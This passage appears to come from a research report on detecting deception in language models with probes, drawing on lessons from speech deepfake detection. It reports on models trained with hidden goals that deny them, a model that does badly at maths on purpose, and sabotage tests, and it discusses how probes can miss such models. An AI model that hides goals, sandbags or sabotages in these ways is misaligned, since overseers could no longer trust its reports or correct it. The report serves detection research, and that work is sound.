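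A model may give a wrong answer about an event that happened after its training data ended. This is an honest mistake, not misuse, and a deception probe should not flag it, because the model doesn't know the answer is wrong. But someone reading the transcript may be unable to tell the mistake from a lie. The rules for checking FIBS labels count a reply as untruthful if it repeats an earlier error as fact, even if the original error was innocent. That is reasonable if the model knows by then that it was wrong. Otherwise, the label marks an error rather than a lie, and a probe trained on many such labels could learn to detect unreliable answers instead of dishonest ones.

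A sincere denial by a model with a hidden goal is the hardest of the four cases for a deception probe. A misuse probe has nothing to detect, because the user has done nothing wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a cloud provider, which it did in answer to 158 of 159 questions about graphics processors from business customers, and never for free users. If its denials to free users are sincere, the deception probe was correct to leave nearly all of them unflagged.

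The evidence for sincerity isn't conclusive. The probe separated those denials from the model's honest denials of unrelated goals with an AUROC of 0.745. If those denials were wholly sincere and the questions were otherwise alike, the AUROC should be about 0.5. The probe may be detecting a trace of the hidden goal or a difference in the subject of the questions, and the available labels can't be used to tell which.

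A second detector can sometimes help show whether a probe's errors come from bad labels or from the probe itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On the two models with a secret belief about the user's gender, the oracle's AUROC was 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.81–0.83 for the axial probe, so the activations contained a strong signal that the probe missed. Both detectors did worst on the model that does badly at maths on purpose. This makes it more plausible that some of that model's denials were not lies, although the oracle still did better than the probe, at 0.80 compared with 0.63.

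Even a perfect lie detector would miss some dangerous models. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model to pursue a harmful goal without making it aware enough of that goal to report it. Such a model would sincerely deny having the goal, and only its behaviour would reveal the problem.

In all four cases, a person can judge from the transcript whether misuse occurred, without knowing what the model believes. Misuse labels are still less certain than speech labels, because a user's purpose may be hidden and reviewers can disagree about what counts as harmful.

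Contextual falsehoods are about as close to the speech case as misuse is, because a reader can find them in the transcript. The sabotage tests are similar because the researchers assigned the hidden tasks, and a language-model judge only had to find the steps that served them. Showing the judge the agent's private reasoning hardly changed its labels. On SHADE-Arena, its labels with the reasoning matched the original ones on an estimated 97.3% of steps, compared with 98.6% when it repeated the original assessment. The comparison is weakest for beliefs that appear nowhere in the text.

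### What carries over from speech

The main methods of speech research are still useful for language models because they guard against training and testing problems that both fields share.

Developers should test probes in several domains. The standard probe was nearly perfect on one of Natarajan and colleagues' datasets and worse than guessing on another, so a developer who tested on only one of them could have concluded that the probe was excellent or useless. For language models, the tests should also include questions at different points in long conversations, which have no counterpart in speech.

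Developers should also compare layers on each new model, because it is hard to predict how much a bad choice will increase error, even among encoders with the same number of layers. When Beheshti and colleagues used the first two and last two layers instead of the selected ones, their mean error on new collections was 5.5 times as high with XLS-R, 3.6 times with XLSR-53 and 1.8 times with WavLM.

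Repeating the training with several random seeds shows which differences are small enough to be due to chance. Three runs of the XLS-R detector that differed only in the seed had mean errors of 4.59%, 4.84% and 5.00%. A single run with layer 8 in place of layer 17 had a mean error of 4.80%. This is within the range of the other three, so it is no evidence that either layer is better.

The data for choosing a probe should be separate from the data for the final test. When Natarajan and colleagues used separate replies to choose one probe for all their datasets, the gain over the standard probe was less than a third of what they got by choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. Some of the larger gain may reflect a real benefit from matching probes to types of deception, but a developer who reported only that figure would be claiming a gain that nobody had achieved with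 probes chosen before seeing the results.

Layer numbers don't transfer reliably between speech encoders. Two of the four layers chosen for XLS-R were among the weaker ones on WavLM, although both encoders have 24 layers of the same width. General advice about depth isn't much more reliable, since the four best layers were all in the first half of WavLM and all in the second half of XLSR-53. There is therefore no reason to expect layer 6 or layer 19 to have any special value in a language model.
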